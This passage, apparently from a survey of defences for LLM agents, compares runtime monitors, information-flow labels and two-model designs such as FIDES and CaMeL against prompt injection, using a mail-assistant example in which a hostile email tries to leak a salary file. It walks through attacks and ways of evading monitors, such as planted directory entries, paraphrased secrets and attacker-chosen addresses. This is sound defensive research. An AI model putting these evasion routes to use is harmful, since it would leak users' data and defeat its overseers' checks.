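As with Agent-C, Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from the same procedures that the benchmark tests. When they replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, the contracts detected only 75.1%. Correcting how the monitor read the most influential event raised this to 75.4%, so they attribute the remaining misses to requirements that no contract covered.

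A count of violations can also overstate the danger. In a replay of another customer-service benchmark, at least 97% of the successful Claude 3.7 runs broke a contract because the model wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn. The policy forbids this, but it is much less serious than a fraudulent refund.

### ProbGuard: acting on a predicted violation

ProbGuard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), learns a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when the estimated risk of a future violation exceeds a threshold. A simple model of this kind is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition between them. Suppose the mail assistant went on to send an outside email without approval in 40 of 1,000 recorded visits to the state "salary file open". The estimated risk in that state is 4%, so a monitor with a 3% threshold would intervene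 when the assistant opens the file, before it writes any email.

The guarantee of such a method is statistical because the true probability *p* is unknown. For *n* independent observations, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) limits the error of the estimate *p̂*:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With *n* = 1,000 and *ε* = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 1.3%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the true risk is below 9%, but a single run may still break the rule. The bound also applies only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. An attacker who plants a new instruction changes the agent's behaviour, and the old counts may then be of little use for estimating the risk. An early warning like this can supplement a gate on `send_mail` but not replace it.

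### Formal monitors on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well general temporal rules detect known attacks by replaying recorded agent runs from AgentDojo and STAC through MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. Each of their five rules requires an approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. A script assigned tools to these kinds of action by searching their names for words such as "delete" or "transfer".

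On the AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). On STAC, they flagged 347 of 483 attack chains (71.8%). Both a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked correctness proof and an independently developed monitor flagged the same 347 chains, so a bug in the monitor probably did not cause the errors.

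The temporal part of the rules added almost nothing on AgentDojo. Each run has a single user message and the agent then works alone, so the user never approves an action and every risky action breaks a rule. A list of suspicious tool names would have flagged the same runs. In the banking suite, where legitimate tasks include payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs.

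More specific rules did better. One flags a payment only if the account has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in structured account data. Another flags mail only if the recipient's address has not appeared in a directory field.

| Suite | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | payment to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% |
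| Workspace | any outgoing data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace | mail to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The benign figures come from only 25 banking runs and 46 workspace runs. Across the benign runs of all the recorded models, there were 75 fewer false alarms in banking and 37 fewer in workspace, with no new ones.

The five general rules flagged 52.4% of GPT-4o's successful attacks before the last harmful call and another 17.7% at that call. They missed the other 577. In STAC, 136 chains ended in an action outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule, changing a calendar or appending text to a file. New rules could cover these actions. Harm that lies only in the wording, such as misinformation or unsafe advice, is harder to detect because it leaves no distinctive pattern of calls. On R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records with many such cases, the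 rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

Xiao and colleagues obtained far fewer false alarms when they replayed AgentDojo runs. Their contracts block a call with side effects if its target came from a tool's output and is not one of the task's legitimate targets. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of benign tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. But they took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task. A deployed monitor has no such solution, so these figures show how the rule performs when the legitimate targets are already known.

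Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks that these contracts missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only diverted the agent from its task, and others achieved their goal in the agent's reply to the user. The remaining 18% used only legitimate values as arguments. Xiao and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 0.79% for contracts learned from recorded attacks, but they tested those contracts on the same attacks.

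A replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The agent might have given up or found a permitted way to reach the same goal.

### Turning text into events

Grounding means turning tool calls and text into the true-or-false facts used in a formula, and small mistakes in it can matter more than the choice of logic. Kekatos and colleagues' script at first counted some Slack tools as approvals because "ack", one of the strings it searched for, appears in "Slack". After they corrected this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

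An attacker can also manipulate grounding. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line, formatted like a directory entry, that named the attacker's account or address. The recipient then counted as known in 94.0% of the flagged banking runs and 99.0% of the flagged workspace runs. They then changed the rule to trust a value only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. This reduced both figures to zero without changing detection or false alarms.

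In that test, no lookup returned the planted line, but a genuine `read_mail` call does return an ordinary injected email. The change therefore protects the mail assistant only if the monitor does not accept the mailbox as a source of known contacts.

Grounding is harder when the fact depends on meaning. Suppose the mail rule applies to confidential messages, and a language model decides which messages are confidential. Write *c*(*m*) if message *m* really is confidential and *ĉ*(*m*) if the model labels it so. The monitor can guarantee

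always, for every message m: (send(m) ∧ outside(m) ∧ ĉ(m)) → once approve(m)

but the company wants this statement with *c* in place of *ĉ*. The second statement follows from the first only if the model recognises every confidential message that the assistant tries to send outside. A false alarm costs the user some time, whereas one miss can release the salary file.

The proof shows only that no confidential message leaves without approval if the classifier labels every confidential message correctly. Tests can estimate how often this condition fails. If the classifier misses 1% of confidential messages independently, the probability of at least one miss in 100 such messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The risk may be higher under attack, because an attacker can inject instructions for the assistant to reword the figures until the classifier accepts them.

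A monitor can at least keep guesses separate from established facts. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts, "satisfied", "violated", "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". In one example, an aircraft with protective medical markings may carry only medical cargo. The cargo field in its manifest looks harmless, and only the free text mentions ammunition. A component that interprets this text can report a presumed violation but cannot issue a definite refusal by itself. Someone still has to decide whether a presumed violation should block the flight. In the paper's simulations, a precautionary policy stopped every attack with no observed false alarms. The four verdicts do not help, however, if the component overlooks the ammunition.

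Deterministic tests avoid the model's errors of judgement but detect less. ContrAgent looks for copied values in a call's arguments, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not track information the model has rewritten. If the salary file contains "84,000" and the assistant writes "eighty-four thousand", a search for the original value finds nothing.

### The claims of "Provably Secure Agent Guardrail"

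Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, treat the language model itself as the adversary. It knows the rules and the checking method, but it can act only through structured requests. A parser translates each request *j* into a formula *F*(*j*), and Z3 checks whether

s ∧ F(j) ∧ Φ

is free of contradiction, where *s* describes the current state and *Φ* contains the safety rules. The system refuses the request if there is a contradiction. Wu and colleagues call this a logical deadlock and invoke Gödel's and Turing's theorems as motivation, but neither theorem plays any part in the proof. The mechanism is a consistency check similar to Agent-C's.

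Their theorem is that if the initial state satisfies the rules, so does every state the agent can reach. The proof uses the same kind of induction as Ferrando's proof about gates, and likewise requires every action to pass through the monitor. It also requires that the model be unable to alter the rules or the recorded state, and that what Wu and colleagues call "structured intent fidelity" holds. They explain why they need this last assumption but don't define it. In the proof, it means that executing a request has exactly the effects its formula describes.

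That assumption causes much of the practical difficulty. Suppose the agent issues a request to run `report.py`, and the formula records only that a script ran. If the script uploads the salary file, the upload never appears in the state, so the theorem does not cover it.

In the experiments, the system stopped every attack in a money-transfer scenario and blocked no legitimate requests, with an average solver time of 0.44 milliseconds. It also stopped a 12-round attempt to take data out of a simulated company network. Wu and colleagues built both scenarios and describe them as illustrations, not statistically representative benchmarks.

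The check also depends on a complete description of the state. Suppose the rules forbid sending confidential attachments outside, and the assistant tries to send a client `summary.pdf`, a file it wrote itself. If the state does not record whether the file is confidential, Z3 can treat it as not confidential and find no contradiction, so the monitor allows the request. A stricter monitor would check whether *s* ∧ *F*(*j*) ∧ ¬*Φ* is satisfiable and permit the request only if it is not. It would then refuse to send any file of unknown status. The parser of Wu and colleagues fixes the arguments of each request as constants, so their check is adequate if the state also fixes every other relevant fact. Whether `summary.pdf` is confidential depends on what the assistant had read when it wrote the file, so the system has to keep track of what the assistant reads.

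## Tracking trust and secrecy with information-flow labels

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data. The label records how far the data is trusted and who may learn it, and anything computed from the data inherits the label. If `summary.pdf` had inherited the salary file's label, the monitor could have blocked it from being sent to the client by checking only the label, not the contents.

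### Lattices of labels

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) arranges labels in a lattice, where *a* ⊑ *b* means that data labelled *a* may flow to a place labelled *b*. Anything computed from data labelled *a* and data labelled *b* gets the join *a* ⊔ *b*, the lowest label at or above both. A higher label would also be safe but would forbid more flows.

The simplest secrecy lattice has two labels, public and secret, with public ⊑ secret. A richer one uses the set of people who may read the data. Fewer readers means a higher label, so the join of two sets is their intersection. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Priya mails Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, also writes to Alex. A reply that an agent drafts after reading both mails has the label

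{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. Nobody attacks the agent in this example. The label prevents an ordinary mistake.

Secrecy rules of the 1970s barred a program from reading data above its clearance and from writing to places below it. Biba's integrity rules, from the same decade, reversed both restrictions. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. The reading rule would prevent a trusted mail assistant from opening mail from strangers. Biba also described a milder "low-water mark" rule, under which a program may read anything, but its own trust level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. Agents that use labels generally follow this version.

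With two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, the order is T ⊑ U, and anything computed from both is untrusted. A full label pairs integrity with a reader set, and the join treats each part separately:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The lowest label is (T, everyone).

### Noninterference as a comparison of two runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the property that labels are meant to protect. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. For an agent, let *d* be the datastore, meaning all the data its tools can read and write, and write *d₁* =ʟ *d₂* if two datastores agree on every public entry. Noninterference then requires

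if d₁ =ʟ d₂, then result(d₁) =ʟ result(d₂)

where result(*d*) is the datastore after the agent has run from *d*. In words, if only the secrets change, the public entries must come out the same. One could run the mail assistant once with a salary of 84,000 in the file and once with 91,000, and the outsider's mailbox would have to be identical afterwards. The same definition covers integrity. If the outsider's mail is replaced with any other text, the entries that count as trusted, such as the list of payments, must not change.

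Taint tracking passes labels from inputs to outputs as the program runs, which gives a monitor a rule it can apply to a single run.

### The planning loop of FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built taint tracking into an agent called FIDES. In its basic version, a planner keeps the conversation and chooses the next action, and a separate loop carries that action out.

1. A new message arrives with a label. The planner appends it to the conversation and joins its label to the conversation's label. The developer's instructions and the user's task normally start at (T, everyone).
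2. The loop sends the conversation to the model. The model's answer gets the label of the whole conversation, joined with the label of the tool list, which is trusted and public and so adds nothing.
3. If the answer is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument take the answer's label.
4. The loop checks these labels against a policy. If the check fails, the formal version ends the run, while the implementation reports the refusal to the model and continues.
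5. If the check succeeds, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and every datastore entry the tool may read. Every entry the tool may write gets this label too.
6. The result becomes the next message.

Under step 5, a file that the assistant writes after reading salaries, such as `summary.pdf`, has the salary file's restrictions, and a later task that opens it inherits them. This works only if the labels last as long as the data. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory and copies it into a report three days later. If the program discards its labels at the end of the first session, the forecast has no label when the agent retrieves it.

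### The hostile mail, label by label

Suppose the outsider emailed the user and copied the manager. If only a mail's sender and recipients may read it, this untrusted mail has the label (U, {user, manager, outsider}). The salary file is trusted, and only the user and the personnel office may read it, so its label is (T, {user, personnel}).

| Event | Label of the event | Conversation's label afterwards |
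|---|---|---|
| 1. The user gives the task | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| 2. The model requests `read_mail` | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| 3. `read_mail` returns the hostile mail | (U, {user, manager, outsider}) | (U, {user, manager, outsider}) |
| 4. The model requests `read_file` on the salary file | (U, {user, manager, outsider}) | (U, {user, manager, outsider}) |
| 5. `read_file` returns the salaries | (U, {user}) | (U, {user}) |
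| 6. The model requests `send_mail` to the outsider | (U, {user}) | the loop refuses the call |

At event 5 the loop joins the label of the request with that of the file:

(U, {user, manager, outsider}) ⊔ (T, {user, personnel}) = (U, {user})

The file is trusted, but the result is not, because the hostile mail may be the reason the assistant opened it.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second permits a call to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read the data. Reading a file is not consequential here, so event 4 passes. Event 6 violates both policies because the call is untrusted and the outsider is not in the set of permitted readers, {user}. Neither check depends on whether the mail looks hostile.

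### What each policy stops on its own

With only the first policy, no outside mail can trigger a payment or a deletion, but a conversation that contains only trusted data may send secrets to anyone. If the user asks the assistant to send the salary file to an auditor, the file goes out even if the model picks the wrong auditor from the address book. Costa and colleagues accept this because they assume that a release from a trusted conversation is intentional.

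With only the second policy, the hostile mail can still control the assistant but cannot leak data to people who aren't allowed to read it. For example, it could make the assistant delete next week's appointments. After event 3, it could also make the assistant send the manager a false message, because the manager is allowed to read everything in the conversation so far.

Enforcing both policies prevents all of this but also blocks the task. After event 3, the summary for the manager passes the second policy and fails the first, even if the mail from outside is harmless. A more lenient sample policy from Microsoft, written for posting to a chat channel, allows the message if the conversation is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise, the system prompts the user. Applied to mail, this rule would allow the summary, and the system would prompt the user before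 event 6.

Microsoft describes using the same approach against a known attack on coding assistants. An attacker opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. Once the agent has read both the issue and the private information, its conversation is labeled untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it to post publicly. GitHub's command-line assistant includes an experimental version of this approach that keeps one label for the whole conversation and covers selected tools.

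### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues do not claim noninterference for their loop. They claim a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take a run that starts from datastore *d₁*, and let *g* be the function that applies the run's tool calls, in the same order and with the same arguments, to any datastore. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

for every d₂ with d₁ =ʟ d₂: g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂)

Under noninterference, the agent chooses again when the secret changes, whereas under explicit secrecy its original choices are replayed. If the assistant's proposed meeting time depends on the salary, as in the earlier example, replaying those choices gives the same time for every salary. The run therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, although the agent violates noninterference.

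Such leaks do occur without any copying. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), an attacker filled a shared page with true and invented facts about a person and asked the agent to clean it up. The attacker could tell which facts were true because the agent refused to delete them.

Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee than noninterference because noninterference would require the loop to forbid nearly every call that might write to a public place after any call that might have read a secret. They note that TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, involved the same trade-off. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network packets, and it treats the language model as deterministic.

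The formal definition fits an agent poorly in one respect, because *g* holds the whole conversation fixed, including tool results. Suppose the model reads 84,000 in the salary file and puts that number in an email to the outsider. A replay on a datastore with a different salary sends 84,000 again, so the run satisfies the definition even though it copies the secret. Excluding such runs would require the definition to count the conversation as part of the datastore. The basic loop blocks this email anyway, along with the one about the meeting, because their arguments have the label (U, {user}). For this loop, the label rules therefore give more protection than the property does, and the paper does not derive the property from them.

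The second policy does allow information to leak through the fact that a call took place. A tool that takes no arguments, such as one that refreshes a public web page, sends no labelled data, but the agent's decision to call it may depend on a salary.

### Why one untrusted mail taints everything after it

In an ordinary program, a tracker can identify which variables an instruction reads. But a language model receives the conversation as a single string, and any token in it may influence any token of the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore concludes that the only safe assumption at present is that the answer depends on every input, and calls the result label explosion. Because the join never lowers a label, one mail from a stranger makes every later call in the conversation untrusted, even those unrelated to the mail. Reader sets shrink in the same way. Ten mails from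 ten different people, each readable only by the user and its sender, leave the user as the only permitted reader.

When Costa and colleagues enforced their policies on the basic loop with GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 75% to 37% in Workspace and from 93.3% to 20% in Slack. FIDES recovers part of this loss by storing untrusted results in variables that the planning model does not see. Other researchers have tried to find out which inputs the model's answer actually depends on.

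### Estimating what the model used

An early attempt was *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024). As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a subset of the messages that accounts for the model's answer, reruns the model on that subset and labels the new answer accordingly. If a stranger's email about a lunch menu made no difference, the second run omits it. The label is then correct for the content of the new answer, since the model never saw the omitted email. But the guarantee doesn't cover the choice of subset, which depended on all the messages, so a hostile email could still affect the answer by changing which other messages remain.

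RTBAS (Zhong et al., 2025) estimates which earlier text influenced the model's output, either from the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token, or by having a second model judge. Neither method proves that the remaining text had no influence.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures in bits how much part of a language model's input influences its output, and proves a bound on that influence. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The method adds random noise *U* with variance *τ* to the embeddings of a stretch of the input, such as one sentence of an email. The information flow from that stretch is the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which measures how much the next token the model produces, *Y*, reveals about the noise. It is zero exactly when *Y* does not depend on the noise.

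Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues approximate the model near the given prompt by a linear function with Gaussian noise. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's internal state moves when the embeddings move, and let *W* be the matrix that turns this state into a score for each possible next token. If *p* is the resulting list of probabilities, *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ describes how they respond to small changes in the scores. The measure is

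GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

and the theorem is

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0

where o(*τ*) is an error that shrinks faster than *τ*. The proof has three steps:

1. The mutual information is the average divergence between the token probabilities under noise and their mean. Replacing the mean with the probabilities for the original prompt can only increase this average.
2. If the model is smooth enough near the prompt, the new average equals half of *τ* times the trace of *M*, up to o(*τ*).
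3. That quantity differs from GIF(*τ*) only by a term of order *τ*².

The proof assistant Lean accepted the whole argument. Štorek and colleagues stress that this certifies the mathematics and does not verify any deployed model.

The bound holds only for very small changes around one prompt, but an attacker can write a completely different sentence, and the derivatives at the original one do not determine its effect. For example, if the model is halfway through copying an attacker's address and is almost certain of the next character, *F* is close to zero. This pushes the measured flow towards zero, even though a different address in the mail would have produced a different character. The theorem also covers only a single output token, while a tool call consists of many.

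In practice, Štorek and colleagues estimate the trace of *M* and rank the input tokens by it. They then use a threshold or a second language model to decide, from the highest-ranked tokens, whether to block the call. Their example is a hiring agent that reads an application with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The estimated flow into the recommendation was 82 bits from the instruction, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the remaining text.

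They tested the ranking on runs of six open-weight models on three benchmarks: AgentDojo; MSB, which contains injections delivered through tools; and AgentDAM, which tests for leaks of private data in a browser. For each action in a run, they measured the share of injected or private tokens among the top-ranked inputs, and the run's score was the largest of these shares. The table shows the AUROC, which is how often a run that violated the policy scored higher than one that did not, where 0.5 is chance.

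| Benchmark | GIF, top 5 tokens | Attention, top 5 | GIF, top 50 tokens | Attention, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

These scores use the benchmarks' own record of which tokens were injected or private, which a deployed system would not have. Even with that record, violating and harmless runs overlap, so any threshold either misses some violations or blocks some harmless runs. To save money, a small model can analyse the runs of a model up to 200 times larger with almost no change in detection, but the theorem then applies to the small model and not to the one that chose the action. GIF is therefore a useful detector with a proved local bound, but it does not give a sound label for a tool call.

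Cai and colleagues also detect flows but don't guarantee finding them all. Their auditor, NeuroTaint, reads the log after a run and gives each label a confidence score. It looks for passages with similar meaning, and if it finds none, it checks whether the agent would still have made the call with the suspicious source removed or replaced. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. A baseline they call FIDES scored far lower, partly because it missed cases where a web page changed the agent's choice of tool. That baseline checks known paths between tools, whereas the loop of Costa and colleagues treats every call after an untrusted web page as untrusted, so the first policy would have blocked the redirected call.

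### Finer labels that stay sound

Some systems from 2026 keep the cautious rule for the model and aim to improve precision elsewhere. *SafeFlow (2026)* passes labels between cooperating agents until an explicit release rule applies, and a model's explanation cannot remove a label. The labels depend on patterns that a developer supplies for each domain, so a secret that matches no pattern may start without a label.

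FlowSeal, a defence by Shim and colleagues, labels private records by owner and uses ordinary code to check every write or share call. They prove that protected data can flow to a less protected place only through a controlled release. To help decide whether to allow that release, a separate model call, shielded from the conversation, compares the protected records with the proposed output. If it misses a paraphrase, the private fact can leak even though the proof holds. In their tests, which exclude prompt injection, 0% to 3.3% of private items leaked.

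*APPA (2026)* deals with unlabelled tools. It records a known label for the run and a list of sources whose labels are still undecided. A classifier may later label these sources, within a limit declared beforehand. The guarantee holds if every label the classifier assigns is at least as strict as the one a complete manual labelling would have given. A classifier that wrongly marks a stranger's web page as trusted breaks this condition.

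*SPA (2026)* gains precision by giving each model call less to read. It checks a written plan step by step, and the label of a step with inputs *x₁* to *xₙ* is

λ(step) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

where *pc* is the label of the data that decided whether the step runs at all. The output of a model call gets this label in full, so an attacker cannot turn untrusted text into trusted text by having a model rewrite it. But a step that reads only the user's own calendar stays trusted even if an earlier step summarised a hostile mail, provided the mail had no say in whether the calendar step runs. The rule never has to guess which inputs the model ignored, because the model did not receive the others. It does require a plan that exists before the agent reads the mail.

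## Keeping untrusted content away from the model that plans

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using one language model to plan and another to read untrusted text, so that a plan can exist before the agent reads any mail. The privileged model, here called the planner, receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. The quarantined model, which does the reading, has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools, stores their results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.

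The mail assistant would summarise the day's mail for the manager as follows:

1. The planner requests `read_mail`. The controller runs it and stores the mail as `$VAR1`.
2. The planner requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the mail into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner requests `send_mail` to the manager with `$VAR2` as the text. The controller fills in the summary and sends the message.

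The instruction to forward the salary file reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot open or send anything. Willison assumes that an attacker may take control of this model at any moment, so the design does not rely on it to resist malicious instructions. The controller must never pass the quarantined model's free text to the planner, but it may pass an answer from a fixed list of categories, because it can check that the answer is on the list. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request gives that text the planner's authority.

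### An address taken from the mail

The two-model pattern protects the choice of tool calls but not the values they use. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the salary file to the auditor whose address is in today's email. The planner cannot read the email, so it has the quarantined model extract the address. A malicious email can make that model return the attacker's address. The assistant then makes the calls the user wanted but sends the file to the attacker.

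Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the discovery of this flaw to Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had just introduced the CaMeL system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Dongol proves that a similar leak exists in his formal model, where a quarantined model compromised by prompt injection copies private notes into a reply and the plan sends it.

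### CaMeL's program and its tags

In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. For the summary task, the program might look like this, where `MANAGER` stands for the address in the user's request:

```
mails   = read_mail("today")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these mails", mails)
send_mail(to=MANAGER, body=summary)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and permitted readers. The tags propagate like labels. CaMeL calls them capabilities, although in older security work a capability is an unforgeable token that grants access to an object. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

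Suppose the hostile mail is the only one today and, as before, the user, the manager and the outsider may read it.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers | What the hostile mail can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MANAGER` | the user's request | everyone | nothing |
| `mails` | the outsider | user, manager, outsider | its own text |
| `summary` | the outsider, through the quarantined model | user, manager, outsider | the entire summary |

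The mail cannot add a `read_file` call or redirect the message, because the planner fixed the calls and the recipient before the assistant read it. As before, the mail can still make the summary false or empty.

The program for the auditor's request is more exposed:

```
mails   = read_mail("today")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the auditor's address", mails)
file    = read_file("salaries")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=file)
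```

Here the tags on `address` show that it came from an outside email. If the policy allows `send_mail` only to trusted recipients, the interpreter refuses the last call or prompts the user to approve the address. It does this even when the address really is the auditor's, because the tags record only where the address came from.

Dongol also checked a plan with tags of this kind. In that plan, the private notes stay secret whatever the quarantined model does, as long as the attacker cannot see the arguments of refused requests. Seeing only the name of the refused tool reveals nothing about the notes.

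CaMeL's protection depends on someone writing a correct policy for every tool. *SPA* contrasts this with labels, where one flow rule covers all tools, but acknowledges that CaMeL's policies can express conditions that comparing labels cannot. Willison worries that ordinary users won't be able to think through such policies. Even a correct policy can fail if the tags it reads are wrong, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a program in which CaMeL misses the influence of a branch that did not run.

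According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Some of those tokens could cost less, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program and a smaller model may be able to do it. If that model runs on the user's machine, the company that hosts the planner never receives the mail.

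### Hiding only what would raise the label

CaMeL's planner sees no tool results. Costa and colleagues hide less in the full version of FIDES, whose planner still chooses one step at a time. After each tool call, FIDES compares the label of every field in the result with the label of the conversation. If

label(field) ⊑ label(conversation)

then adding the field cannot raise the conversation's label, and the planner sees it. Otherwise FIDES stores the field and its label in a new variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The conversation's label stays the same either way.

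In the earlier trace, the hostile mail would raise the conversation's label, so FIDES hides the mail in a variable. The planner can pass this variable to the `query_llm` tool, which has a quarantined model write the summary into a second variable. The planner then requests `send_mail` with the manager's address and the second variable.

The basic loop gave every part of this request the same untrusted label. Now the choice of tool and the recipient have the label (T, everyone), and only the message text has (U, {user, manager, outsider}). A policy can require a trusted call and a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text, so the manager gets the summary. If the planner needs to read a variable, it can call `inspect`, which adds the contents to the conversation and raises the conversation's label accordingly.

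### Tasks whose steps are in the data

Hiding tool results works only if the planner can choose its calls without them. Costa and colleagues express this as a property of the task. Let *D* be the set of datastores the agent might start from, and let Sol(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve the task from datastore *d*. Each sequence contains the tool calls and the final answer. The task is data-independent if

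there is a sequence π such that, for every d in D, π ∈ Sol(d)

or in words: one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. Otherwise the task is data-dependent. For the summary task to count as data-independent, a call that refers to an earlier result by name must count as the same call whatever the result contains.

They sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand. Some data-independent tasks only move results from one tool to another. Others, such as writing a summary, also need a quarantined model to process the text.

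| Suite | Data-independent, no quarantined model | Data-independent, with quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

A program written in advance can handle some tasks whose steps depend on data. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the mail for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The right tool calls depend on the mail, but the request covers both cases, so the planner can handle them with an `if` statement.

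The planner cannot write a fixed program for "Carry out the tasks in my to-do list", because the list might ask for a payment, a booking or a phone call, and the program would need a branch for every possible entry. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the two-model pattern to agents that operate a computer's screen, also concludes that the pattern cannot solve tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data. The user has asked the agent to follow instructions in the data, so if outsiders can add entries to the list, a planted entry looks like any other. FIDES can inspect the list, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and the first policy blocks every later payment or booking.

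### Letting a one-bit answer through

For the meeting request, the planner needs to learn only whether one exists. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a type that the planner specifies, and it enforces the restriction while the model generates the answer. It then adds the type to the label. The types form a lattice ordered by how much information they can carry, for example

boolean ⊑ enumeration of three options ⊑ string

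and the join of two full labels joins the security parts and the types separately. A yes-or-no answer from a stranger's public web page has the label ((U, everyone), boolean), while a free-text answer from the same page has the label ((U, everyone), string). A policy can accept the boolean as a basis for a consequential action and reject the string.

The assistant would handle the meeting request in five steps:

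1. It calls `read_mail`, and FIDES hides the text.
2. It calls `query_llm` with the question whether the mail contains a meeting request, and restricts the answer to a boolean.
3. It inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is "yes", it calls `query_llm` again to extract the date, time and participants into a variable.
5. It creates the event from that variable without reading it.

After step 3, the conversation contains one untrusted bit. An attacker can choose that bit but cannot use it to give the planner a new instruction. The attacker can still cause an unwanted event, and can also choose its details if the policy does not check the arguments in step 5.

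An enumeration of *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. Costa and colleagues mention one with three options: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email. It carries less than 1.6 bits, but an attacker who controls the answer can still have an email forwarded. The harm depends on what the options do, which the type does not specify. Information also accumulates over repeated questions, since ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations. Anyone writing a policy that accepts booleans therefore needs to consider how many the planner may request and which actions each can trigger.

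Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their evaluation because they found them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The results below therefore give no evidence about how well this exception works or how much risk it adds.

### What FIDES gained and lost

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo's user tasks completed when there was no attack. "Basic" is the loop in which the planner reads every tool result.

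| Model | Planner | Policies | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
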